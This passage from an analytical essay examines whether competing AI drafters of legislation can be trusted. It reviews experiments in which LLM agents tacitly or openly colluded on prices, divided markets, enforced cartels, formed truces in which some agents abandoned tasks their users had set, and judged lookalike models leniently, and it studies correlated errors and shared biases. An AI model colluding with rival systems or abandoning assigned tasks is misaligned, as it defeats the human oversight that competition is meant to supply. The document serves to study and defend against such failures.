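Agents that can talk to each other collude more openly. In August 2026 Anthropic described a pricing game among three to eight of its Claude agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private message channel, one agent offered in round 1 to "coordinate who covers which niches", much as drafters might divide the subjects of a bill. By round 3 the agents had agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny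 by watching a public board of listings.

Other agents have divided markets without exchanging messages. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two AI-run firms could each sell two products. Each firm withdrew from the product the other could make more cheaply. *Institutional AI* (2026), which uses the same kind of market, notes that these agents had a lasting memory of earlier rounds. Rival drafters might similarly each concentrate on the subjects they handle best. This would look like sensible specialisation, so the ratifier could easily miss that the drafters were not competing.

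### Number and diversity

Keppo and colleagues tested which differences between agents weaken collusion. They used open-source DeepSeek models, with ten runs for each combination and up to 1,000 rounds per run. They told some agents to be patient, with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, and others to consider only the current round. For two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92.

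| Agents | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two agents concerned only with the current round | $1.47 | about 0% |
| One of each | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient agents of different sizes | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
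| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

The agents in the fifth row differed only in model size. They took more than twice as long as two equal agents to settle on a price, but the price was almost the same. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. A council that used a developer's flagship model and its cheaper version as rival drafters might therefore gain very little protection against collusion.

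The last three rows make larger groups look more competitive than they were. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, but the competitive price falls as sellers join. Under the paper's demand formula, it is about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. The agents' prices were roughly 46, 23 and 15 percent above those levels. The three agents charged exactly what a monopolist who owned all three firms would charge. Adding agents beyond three clearly lowered prices, but even five agents did not bring them down to the competitive level. The five agents also never settled on a common price, so their figure is the average of the lowest prices in the final round.

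All these agents came from similar models, whereas rival drafting would use systems from different developers. Lee tested this with the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, in markets of four sellers. Lee measured the share of a monopoly's extra profit that the sellers captured.

Four Claude agents captured 79 percent on average, four Gemini agents 72 percent and four DeepSeek agents 24 percent. The GPT agents captured none, mostly because their prices drifted above the monopoly price and drove customers away. Two Gemini and two Claude agents together captured 92 percent, more than four agents of either model did. Across all the combinations, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model ones.

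The one clear exception was the market with one agent from each developer. It captured only 2 percent on average, and half of its 20 runs ended near the competitive outcome, but three came close to monopoly profits. The GPT agent may partly explain the low average, because markets with GPT agents seldom settled on any price. Lee also cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues of two-seller markets, in which models from different developers colluded about as much as identical ones. So hiring from two developers is probably not enough to prevent collusion, and a ratifier should test the particular combination it intends to use.

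Lee traces much of the pattern to how the agents began. The Gemini agents opened at $3.00 in every run, lowered their prices over about the first 30 rounds, and then rarely responded to cheaper rivals. In the markets they shared with Claude or DeepSeek agents, prices stayed high, but the Gemini agents earned less than the partners that priced just below them. If drafters behaved similarly, one system that started with gentle criticism could lead the others to do the same. The system that started the pattern might not gain the most from it, which would make blame hard to assign.

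Drexler's list also recommends opposed goals, but giving AIs conflicting instructions may not keep their goals opposed. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. The copies sabotaged each other at first, but with the Mythos 5 model, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce. In several runs the agents held a contest to choose the language, and in one of these the losers gave up the tasks their users had set.

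A truce was a good result there because the alternative was sabotage, but it would hurt tenants if their AI drafter settled with the landlords' drafter and stopped pressing their case. The council might take the compromise to mean that neither side had serious objections left.

### Whether anyone punishes a defector

High prices alone do not prove that sellers have formed a cartel, because sellers may be following a crude rule, such as always charging twice their costs. In a cartel, members who undercut the others can expect punishment, usually a period of low prices, which makes undercutting unprofitable.

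Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, devised a test to tell the two apart. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compare how its rival behaves in the copy and in the original. If both firms charge $1.81 and one drops to $1.63, a rival that matches the cut will also charge $1.63 in the next round. The test must allow for ordinary competition, because a seller interested only in its current profit would also follow part of the cut.

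Of nine AI pricing agents that relied on instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished its rival. When the rival cut its price by 10 percent, GPT-5.2 matched the full cut, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have matched about 37 percent of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Other agents wrote about price wars and retaliation but never retaliated. Tran and Yu also found that an agent told to consider only current profit produced the same statistical pattern that Fish and colleagues had read as consistent with punishment. This weakens that evidence but leaves the high prices unexplained.

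Training can accidentally teach models to punish a rival for cutting prices. Tran and Yu trained some copies of small models against a rival that matched every price, and others against a rival that often cheated. The first group learned to keep prices high but never to punish price cuts, while the second learned to match them. When each model then played against itself, both kinds charged twice their costs and earned the same profits. Only the second kind could enforce the high prices, and only in four of nine training runs.

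The remedy depends on why drafters stay silent about each other's faults. Those that fear retaliation should speak up if they know they will never meet again, but those that are silent out of habit will probably stay silent even in a single contest. Habitual silence is better for the ratifier in one respect, because an outsider who exposes faults would face no organised response. A ratifier could adapt the test by planting a criticism of one draft and comparing the reply with what the same system writes in an untouched copy of the debate.

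### From prices to clauses

Pricing games probably exaggerate the danger of collusion in some respects. Every seller in them has instructions to pursue profit, and all the sellers profit when prices rise. A drafter instructed to serve the council has no comparable reward for leaving out a right of appeal. It would need some other goal, such as serving its developer's interest in a weak liability clause.

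It is also harder to coordinate on a particular omission than on a price. Sellers only have to match one number, and round figures are obvious choices. A bill could leave out any of a hundred safeguards, and two drafters that never communicate would have to choose the same one. They could much more easily spare each other's weak clauses, because each would only have to keep its criticism mild. Of the forms of collusion described above, this one seems the most likely to arise without communication.

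In other respects, collusion is more worrying in drafting than in pricing. Customers can see that a price has risen, and an economist who knows the costs can estimate the competitive price. There is nothing comparable to measure when a bill lacks a safeguard. Both sides also get hundreds of rounds of data in the experiments, while a council might see a few dozen bills before the developers replace the models.

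The experiments show that present-day agents can keep prices high without being told to collude or being able to message each other. Results varied widely between set-ups, which supports Drexler's view that the design matters. But the experiments don't settle his dispute with Yudkowsky, because most of them used small or cheap models, far less capable than the superintelligent systems Yudkowsky had in mind.

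### Arranging the contest

A ratifier's first priority should probably be to avoid relying on only two drafters. The evidence favours at least four or five systems, from as many developers as possible. Some could act only as critics, as Drexler suggests, and a critic with no draft of its own loses nothing if the council rejects every draft.

Adding an outsider may help more than adding another regular participant. Garra compared three ways of lowering prices. A warning in the instructions reduced them somewhat, and a financial penalty tied to expected harm brought them close to the competitive level. Adding an active third seller, which the paper calls a random entrant, worked best. A legislature could similarly bring in a system that the regular drafters have not encountered. The parallel is loose because a new seller takes customers directly, while a new critic has to persuade the ratifier.

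Separating the agents requires limiting what they can observe as well as blocking messages between them, as the matching prices on Anthropic's public board demonstrate. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they set a price every round and saw the full history of their rivals' prices. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only occasionally moved towards competitive prices. The set-ups differed in several ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of hiding information, but it is consistent with Keppo and colleagues' finding that prices rose less when one agent could not see its rival's past prices.

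Keeping the drafters completely separate would defeat the purpose of rival drafting, because they cannot criticise texts they have not seen. The ratifier could show each critic the drafts but hide the authors' names and the other critics' comments. A drafter would then find it harder to tell which rival had stopped colluding and criticised its draft. Publishing everything after the vote would restore transparency, but developers could then train later models on the published material.

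Drafters that compete only once cannot threaten to retaliate against each other on the next bill. A country adopting a constitution might hold only one contest, and a legislature could use a fresh copy of each system for every bill, with no memory of earlier ones. But several rounds of criticism and reply within one contest would bring back some of the repetition. The series of debates that could serve as a record for later courts would therefore also give the drafters more chances to settle into a truce.

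Wiping the drafters' memories after each bill makes it harder for them to trade favours, but it also makes the legislature more dependent on its own staff's records when someone asks about an old clause.

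## How alike independently built drafters are and what shared bias costs

Two drafters can leave the same fault unmentioned without colluding, because both miss it. Precautions against collusion do little to prevent this, since systems trained on the same material will miss the same things even if they never communicate.

A council needs drafters whose errors are independent, so that when one overlooks a fault, the others are no more likely than usual to overlook it too. Hiring from several developers does not guarantee this. Two newspapers with rival owners can print the same mistake if both took the story from the same news agency.

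### The cost of a common blind spot

Suppose a council uses four drafters, and each misses a given flaw 20 percent of the time. If their misses are independent, the probability that all four miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent, which is about one or two flaws in every 1,000.

Now suppose that 10 percent of flaws lie in a blind spot common to all the drafters. They might all overlook harm to tenants who pay for water through their rent, for example. If each drafter still misses 20 percent of flaws overall, it misses all of those in the blind spot and about 11 percent of the rest. All four drafters would then miss about 10 percent of the same flaws, or roughly 100 of the 1,000.

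The table shows the share of flaws that every drafter misses.

| Number of drafters | Independent misses | 2% of flaws in a common blind spot | 10% of flaws in a common blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.1% | 10.01% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.02% | 10.00% |

The council could not find out which column describes its situation by testing the drafters one at a time, because a single drafter misses 20 percent of flaws in every column.

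A second drafter is worth having in every column. With the larger blind spot, though, a fifth drafter changes almost nothing, while a mediocre reader with different weaknesses could help a lot. For example, if a member of the public misses half of all flaws, including half of those in the blind spot, adding that person to the four drafters would cut the share of flaws that get through from 10 to 5 percent.

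### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often more than 350 models make the same errors. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard where 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33 percent of the time. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

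Models from the same company shared errors more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on Helm. Accuracy made a bigger difference on Helm. Kim and colleagues estimate that when two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 74 percent of the time. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this agreement, since two good models that both gave the true answer would be counted as sharing an error. People and models are also both more likely to choose some wrong answers than others.

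The same researchers simulated a job market resembling the four-drafter example, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm ranked real CVs with a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every rejection was an error, but applying to 20 firms helped applicants much less than it would have if the firms had judged them independently.

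*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models are, correcting for the fact that accurate models often agree because they are usually right. In the four-drafter example, two independent drafters would both catch a flaw 64 percent of the time and both miss it 4 percent of the time, so they would agree 68 percent of the time by chance. With the 10 percent blind spot, they agree 82 percent of the time. That is 14 points above chance out of a possible 32, for a similarity score of 0.44. Independent models score 0 and identical ones score 1. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model favoured and how confident it was.

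Goel and colleagues calculated this score for 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models had higher scores, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind a council would use.

These findings are also a reason not to let an AI system choose between the drafts. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of the answers from a Llama model made by Meta. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model did better than the small Qwen model, scoring 51 percent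 against 41 percent. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of inflation and explain that a judge accepts a wrong answer it would have given itself. An AI adviser with the drafters' blind spot would likewise approve a flawed clause.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found strong overlap when it compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. Among human forecasters, it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If n equally good forecasters have errors that correlate at r, their average is as accurate as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. Three models at 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people at 0.2.

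*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, 30 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones. The highest correlations come from *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), in which models estimated how strongly various factors affect an outcome. Across 34 estimates, the errors of Claude Opus 4.7 correlated at 0.96 and 0.97 with those of two Gemini models.

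Part of that overlap came from one common confusion between a factor's overall association with an outcome and its effect when other factors stay the same. A drafter with this confusion might require owners to install locked gates because homes with gates lose fewer meters, when those homes actually lose fewer because they are on safer streets. A rival with the same confusion would find the argument convincing.

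*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports the closest real case to the four-drafter example. Four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172 of them, or 5.7 percent. If their errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong about 49 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, to produce that many shared errors. Some of the questions may simply be hard for everyone, but a ratifier who needed at least one correct answer would still have had none on those 172.

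### Open-ended writing

Drafting a bill is more like writing an essay than answering a multiple-choice question, and the evidence on open-ended writing is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the results formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent, followed by many rarer images. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. Their main objection is that the original study compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, and almost any set of writers would look alike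 by that standard. The original study also had no human comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Even by a stricter standard, though, the original study's answers were very similar two to three times as often as answers that expressed different ideas.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, found that answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike across different models than across different people.

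The long tail is somewhat encouraging for a council because it shows that the models can produce alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request, including one that told the model to avoid what most models would write. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. A council that asked for unusual drafts might therefore get a more even mix of approaches but few new ones.

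### Value judgements

Models from different developers also make similar moral judgements. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of human annotators on 88 to 89 percent of cases, and they agreed with one another on 91 percent. If the verdicts were yes-or-no and each model departed from the majority independently, they would have agreed on only about 80 percent of cases. So when one model departs from the majority view, the others often do too.

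Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave five American and five Chinese models 3,000 dilemmas adapted from requests for advice on Reddit. Each possible answer reflected one of ten basic values, such as security or achievement, and the researchers built a profile of how often each model chose each value. The profiles of every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or more, while those of pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because each person answered only about 110 questions, which makes their profiles noisier. Two models can also have the same profile but disagree about particular dilemmas.

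The models' average profile had a correlation of 0.99 with the human average, so the study provides no evidence that the models share an unusual ranking of values. But disputes over a bill are often between people who differ from the average in opposite directions, and near-identical drafters would represent neither side well.

Some evidence suggests that models also tend towards uncontroversial subjects. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that models and people drew from stories. The models overused widely shared values such as security and benevolence and underused contested ones such as power. Readers preferred the models' versions anyway, so ratifiers might not object to a set of drafts that all avoided contested subjects.

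The measurement closest to drafting is in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, by Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026). They asked 26 models from six developers to put a number on what is legally reasonable in 25 situations, and compared the answers with those of a sample of people. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but were much more uniform. For example, most models answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home for repairs. Several of the models' typical answers were also more favourable to governments and companies than people's were.

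| What is a reasonable amount? | People (median) | Models (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

The models disagreed among themselves about the length of detention more than people did. Half of the models' answers were within 60 days of their median, compared with 8 days for people. Yet a randomly chosen model answer gave a longer detention than a randomly chosen human one about 94 percent of the time. A council with three rival drafts allowing 30, 90 and 180 days might think it was seeing a full debate, although all three would allow much longer than most people consider reasonable.

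Knowledge of the law may explain part of the gap. US immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing people ordered to leave, and 24 hours is a common legal minimum for a landlord's notice. But drafters that fall back on existing law share a bias towards it, which is a drawback when a bill is meant to change the law.

### Where developers' models differ

Models from different developers can still behave quite differently when values conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) compared 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 requests written to force a choice between two reasonable values. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a new computer system will halve costs. At least two models differed significantly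 on more than 220,000 requests, and on more than 70,000 the disagreement extended to most of the models.

The differences depended partly on which company made the model. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models tended to prioritize emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok tended to prioritize efficiency. The researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so these counts don't show how often drafters would differ over an ordinary bill. The counts are compatible with Huang and colleagues' results, because models with the same overall priorities can still settle a particular conflict differently.

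In one part of the study, Zhang and colleagues had three models from different developers judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its own models. Any two judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same wording. Rival drafters could reveal ambiguous wording to a ratifier in the same way. If one reads "adequate security measures" as requiring a locked gate and another does not, the clause needs a definition, and the council learns this without anyone setting out to criticise the draft. Agreement would be less informative, since all the drafters might share a reading that a court would reject.

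Another sign of variety comes from *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted thousands of values into moral categories. Their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In about 4 percent of cases, all three chose different categories.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) compared how models from five developers treat other AI agents. Claude Opus 4.8 was more inclined to offer comfort and GPT-5.5 to offer practical help. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also treated agents from their own family better, while Grok 4.3 treated its own family worse. The study did not test whether models also criticise work from their own family more gently, but that possibility is another reason to hide the drafters' names.

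### Why the models are alike

Most of the likely causes of similarity between models have little to do with who owns them. Patel and colleagues point out that many leading models learned from overlapping collections of web text, such as those drawn from Common Crawl, a large public archive of websites. Most use the same basic design and begin by learning to predict the next word of a text. Developers then use similar methods to turn them into assistants. If few people have written online about a kind of legal flaw, every model will have had little chance to learn about it.

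A more direct cause is distillation, training one model on another's outputs. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports the agencies' claims that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on material from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Fable. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*.

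China rejects the accusation. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that its embassy in Washington called it a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry, and that its foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. According to a US official quoted in Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, Chinese regulators had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with US officials in July, but said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property. Reuters adds that distillation is legal and common in other countries, and that it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

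American companies have also built on their rivals' models. According to Engadget, OpenAI noted that Elon Musk had admitted in court to using output from OpenAI's models to train xAI's. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models. So a council that hired Claude, GPT, Grok and Kimi might have fewer than four independent sources, even though the models come from four companies.

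Still, in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, models from the same family were not detectably more alike in their errors than models from different families. This suggests that the similarity comes more from common data and methods than from distillation or other direct descent, at least for small models.

### Many copies of one model

A council could also run several copies of one system and give each a different role. Anthropic has shown that such copies can make the same choices. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 of them independently named their working copy of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program.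 The agents working on similar programs also ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

Copies also tend to neglect facts that only one of them knows, as groups using most models did in Anthropic's earlier test with privately held facts. Human groups do the same, because members keep their private facts to themselves or stop pressing them once a consensus has formed. Giving each drafter different background documents would therefore help a council only if the drafters shared what they learned and kept pressing it.

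These results apply to copies of one model, since every agent in the experiments was a Claude. Anthropic expects agents from different companies to vary more. The findings are best read as a warning against the cheapest version of rival drafting, in which one subscription provides the drafter, the rival and the critic.

### When both drafters prefer the worse text

Even drafters that notice a flaw may have no reason to mention it. In the earlier two-text example, text B had a hidden fault, and the two drafters valued the text at 0.65 and 0.35. Drafter 2 preferred text A and exposed the fault. We can now add a bias of 0.3 towards B that both drafters share, perhaps from training or from an interest common to all AI developers.

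| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifier | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Drafter 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Drafter 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Both drafters now prefer B. Drafter 2 would lose 0.05 by exposing the fault, so it keeps quiet. The ratifier adopts B and loses 0.10. The drafters still differ by 0.30 over B, but they could argue about how good it is without either mentioning the fault.

In the weighted alignment condition, any weight on drafter 1 worsens the fit to the ratifier's values, so the best fit puts all the weight on drafter 2. Drafter 2 now has the same values as the two silent drafters in the earlier example, so ε is again 0.075 and the theorem does not rule out the loss.

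A shared bias below 0.25 would have done no harm here, because Drafter 2 originally preferred A by that much and would still have had a reason to expose the fault. With a shared bias of 0.2, for example, it would have valued B at 0.55 and A at 0.60. Strongly opposed interests can therefore outweigh a moderate shared bias, which strengthens the case for instructing drafters to represent opposing sides.

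Models seem able to follow such instructions. Huang and colleagues asked four models to identify the option that matched a given value, and the models were correct 89 percent of the time on average. They were only slightly less reliable at choosing that option when told to answer as a person who strongly held the value, and the largest drop for any value was 6.6 percentage points. But an instruction cannot remove a blind spot, because a system told to argue for tenants can raise only the harms it notices.

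### How to find a shared bias

Comparing the drafts with one another will not reveal a bias they all share, so the council needs to compare them with something from outside the group.

The council could start by having lawyers plant flaws in a set of bills and record which ones each drafter misses. Suppose they plant 200. If four drafters each miss 20 percent independently, the council should expect at most one flaw that all four missed. If the drafters share a blind spot that covers 10 percent of the flaws, it should expect about 20. Even a much smaller test would probably detect a difference that large. People should write the flaws, because an AI system would tend to plant the kinds that other AI systems already look for. The test would still cover only flaws that somebody thought of.

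Drafts written by people can reveal flaws that nobody thought to plant, even if the drafts are not good law. If a tenants' association wrote a single page on what a water-meter bill should contain, it might mention a right of appeal that all the AI drafts left out. For questions with a number as the answer, the council could copy Patel and colleagues and survey residents before they see any draft. It would have to make sure that people wrote the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions, so did not use them as a baseline.

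The council could also commission a drafter built to differ from the others, for example one trained mainly on court disputes and complaints to regulators. A different architecture may not be enough, since Goel and colleagues found signs that models with an unusual architecture still make mistakes similar to those of other models.

Changing the form of the task is a cheaper way to reduce shared errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into precise specifications, either twice in one formal language or once in each of two. When both versions were wrong, using different languages reduced how often they were wrong in the same way, from 25 to 22 percent on one set of tasks and from 10 to 6 percent on another. For a bill, one system could write the clauses while another wrote step-by-step instructions for a clerk.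 The instructions for the negligence clause would have to state whether an unlocked gate counts as negligence, and the council could then check whether the clause supports that answer.

An unusual drafter will often be weaker, because the most accurate models tend to be the most alike. It can still be worth including, as the example of the mediocre reader shows. But it will probably raise more false alarms than the others, and the council will have to work out which of its objections are real.

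## Whether ratifiers can make use of rival drafts

Rival drafters that neither collude nor share a blind spot will often disagree. The ratifier then has to choose between them on a subject she knows less about than they do. The formal guarantees for competition mostly assume that the ratifier draws the right conclusions from what the drafters tell her. Real councillors and voters may not, and the voting rules also limit what they can do with a second draft.

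### Three voting rules

In the 1980s the political scientists Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel studied this problem for committees in the US Congress. In their 1989 model, two committee members know which policy would be best for the legislature, but the legislature does not. One member prefers a policy somewhat above the legislature's ideal, and the other prefers one somewhat below it. Gilligan and Krehbiel compared three rules.

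| Rule | What the two members submit | What the legislature may adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Two recommendations | Any policy |
| Closed | A bill from one, a speech from the other | The bill or the status quo |
| Modified | Two bills | Either bill or the status quo |

The modified rule is closest to rival drafting. Swiss ballots with a counter-proposal follow this rule and add a tie-breaking question. The closed rule resembles having one AI system write the bill while another only criticises it. Under the open rule, a council would listen to both drafters and then write whatever it liked.

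Suppose the best policy is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ratifier's loss is the square of its error. The middle column below shows the ratifier's losses if the two drafters propose 1.0 and 0.8. In the last column, the low drafter exaggerates and proposes 0.3 instead of 0.8.

| What the ratifier does | Loss with drafts of 1.0 and 0.8 | Loss with drafts of 1.0 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the drafts | 0 | 0.0625 |
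| Adopts the higher draft | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Adopts the lower draft | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Ignores both and chooses 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

A ratifier that cannot tell which of the moderate drafts is better should still use them. Choosing between them by coin toss gives a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.16 for ignoring both and choosing the middle of the scale. When one draft is exaggerated, a coin toss gives an average loss of 0.185, so ignoring both drafts is slightly better.

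Averaging works perfectly in the first case only because the drafts err by the same amount in opposite directions. The modified rule does not allow averaging, and many clauses have no midpoint anyway, such as whether a bill requires owners to lock their gates. But the modified rule discourages exaggeration, as in New Jersey's contests between maps, provided the ratifier can tell which draft is closer to what it wants.

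When a group votes on three options, each option can lose to another by a majority, even if every member understands all three. Suppose a third of a council ranks draft A first, draft B second and the status quo last. Another third prefers B, then the status quo, then A, and the rest prefer the status quo, then A, then B. Two-thirds of the council then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to the status quo, and two-thirds prefer the status quo to A. If the council votes on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

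### A laboratory test of two advisers

Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, tested the open and closed rules on 320 students in Hong Kong. They did not test the modified rule, so their evidence on rival drafting is indirect.

In each round, a computer drew a number from 0 to 100 and showed it to two advisers but not to the decision maker, who wanted to choose that exact number. One adviser wanted a decision above the number and the other wanted one equally far below it, by 10 in some sessions and 20 in others. The advisers sent their figures at the same time. Under the open rule, the decision maker could choose any number. Under the closed rule, the decision maker had to choose either the first adviser's figure or a status quo of 50. For comparison, some decision makers heard from only one adviser and could choose any number. Everyone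 kept the same role for 30 rounds, with new partners each round.

Each player earned 100 points minus d²/50, where d was the distance between the decision and that player's ideal. The decision maker lost 2 points for an error of 10 and 18 points for an error of 30. Nobody could earn less than zero in a round. The researchers paid each student the average from three randomly chosen rounds, at ten points to the Hong Kong dollar. Including a fee for showing up, students earned about US$16 on average.

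The table shows the average squared error and, in brackets, its square root, which is the size of a typical error. The first row shows the error a decision maker with no advice could expect from always choosing 50.

| Advice | Bias of 10 | Bias of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 833 (28.9) | 833 (28.9) |
| One adviser | 134 (11.6) | 383 (19.6) |
| Two advisers, open rule | 94 (9.7) | 307 (17.5) |
| Two advisers, closed rule | 131 (11.5) | 368 (19.2) |

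Advice helped a great deal, but two advisers did not help significantly more than one. Battaglini and colleagues attribute this to a "confusion effect". People with one adviser tended to follow the advice, while people who received two conflicting figures tended to ignore both. With a bias of 20, about 11 percent of decisions under the open rule were within half a point of 50, although the true number was that close to 50 only 0.5 percent of the time.

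This result is weaker evidence against rival drafting than it appears. Under the open rule, average squared errors were lower with two advisers than with one, by 30 percent at the smaller bias and 20 percent at the larger. The comparison used only four groups of players per arrangement, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The students also had little reason to try harder, since at the larger bias the improvement from a second adviser was worth about 1.5 points a round, or 15 Hong Kong cents.

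Someone who chose 50 may still have used the advice. At the larger bias, the two advisers' figures were 75 points apart on average, and many advisers went all the way to 0 or 100. A decision maker who carefully averaged 0 and 100 would also have chosen 50. Some of the confusion was therefore probably a reasonable response to useless advice.

Another reason the second adviser added so little is that the first was more informative than the standard model predicts. In that model, one adviser can at best reduce the squared error to about 308 with a bias of 10 and 608 with a bias of 20. The students did much better than that with one adviser, as people usually do in such experiments.

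The theorists differ on how a legislature should respond when its advisers disagree. Gilligan and Krehbiel assumed that it would ignore both and choose the middle, 50. That threat can keep advisers honest when the true number is far from the middle. If the number is 20 and the high adviser wants 30, the adviser prefers 20 to 50. If the number is 45, the adviser wants 55, so it would rather cause a disagreement and get 50. Krishna and Morgan found a subtler response to disagreement, under which the advisers reveal everything at either level of bias. The students behaved more as Gilligan and Krehbiel predicted, with errors that rose steeply with the bias. Krishna and Morgan's theory, the most encouraging about rival advice, therefore requires decision makers to handle disagreement with a skill that these students did not show.

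The closed rule gave the first adviser a lot of power. At the smaller bias, the decision matched the first adviser's ideal about 60 percent of the time and the decision maker's own ideal 3 percent of the time. In a variation where the second adviser named a range instead of a single figure, the squared error at the smaller bias fell to 75, significantly lower than with one adviser. The improvement at the larger bias was not significant. A council could similarly ask an AI critic for a range of reasonable deadlines instead of a rival figure.

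### Experiments in which a second adviser helped

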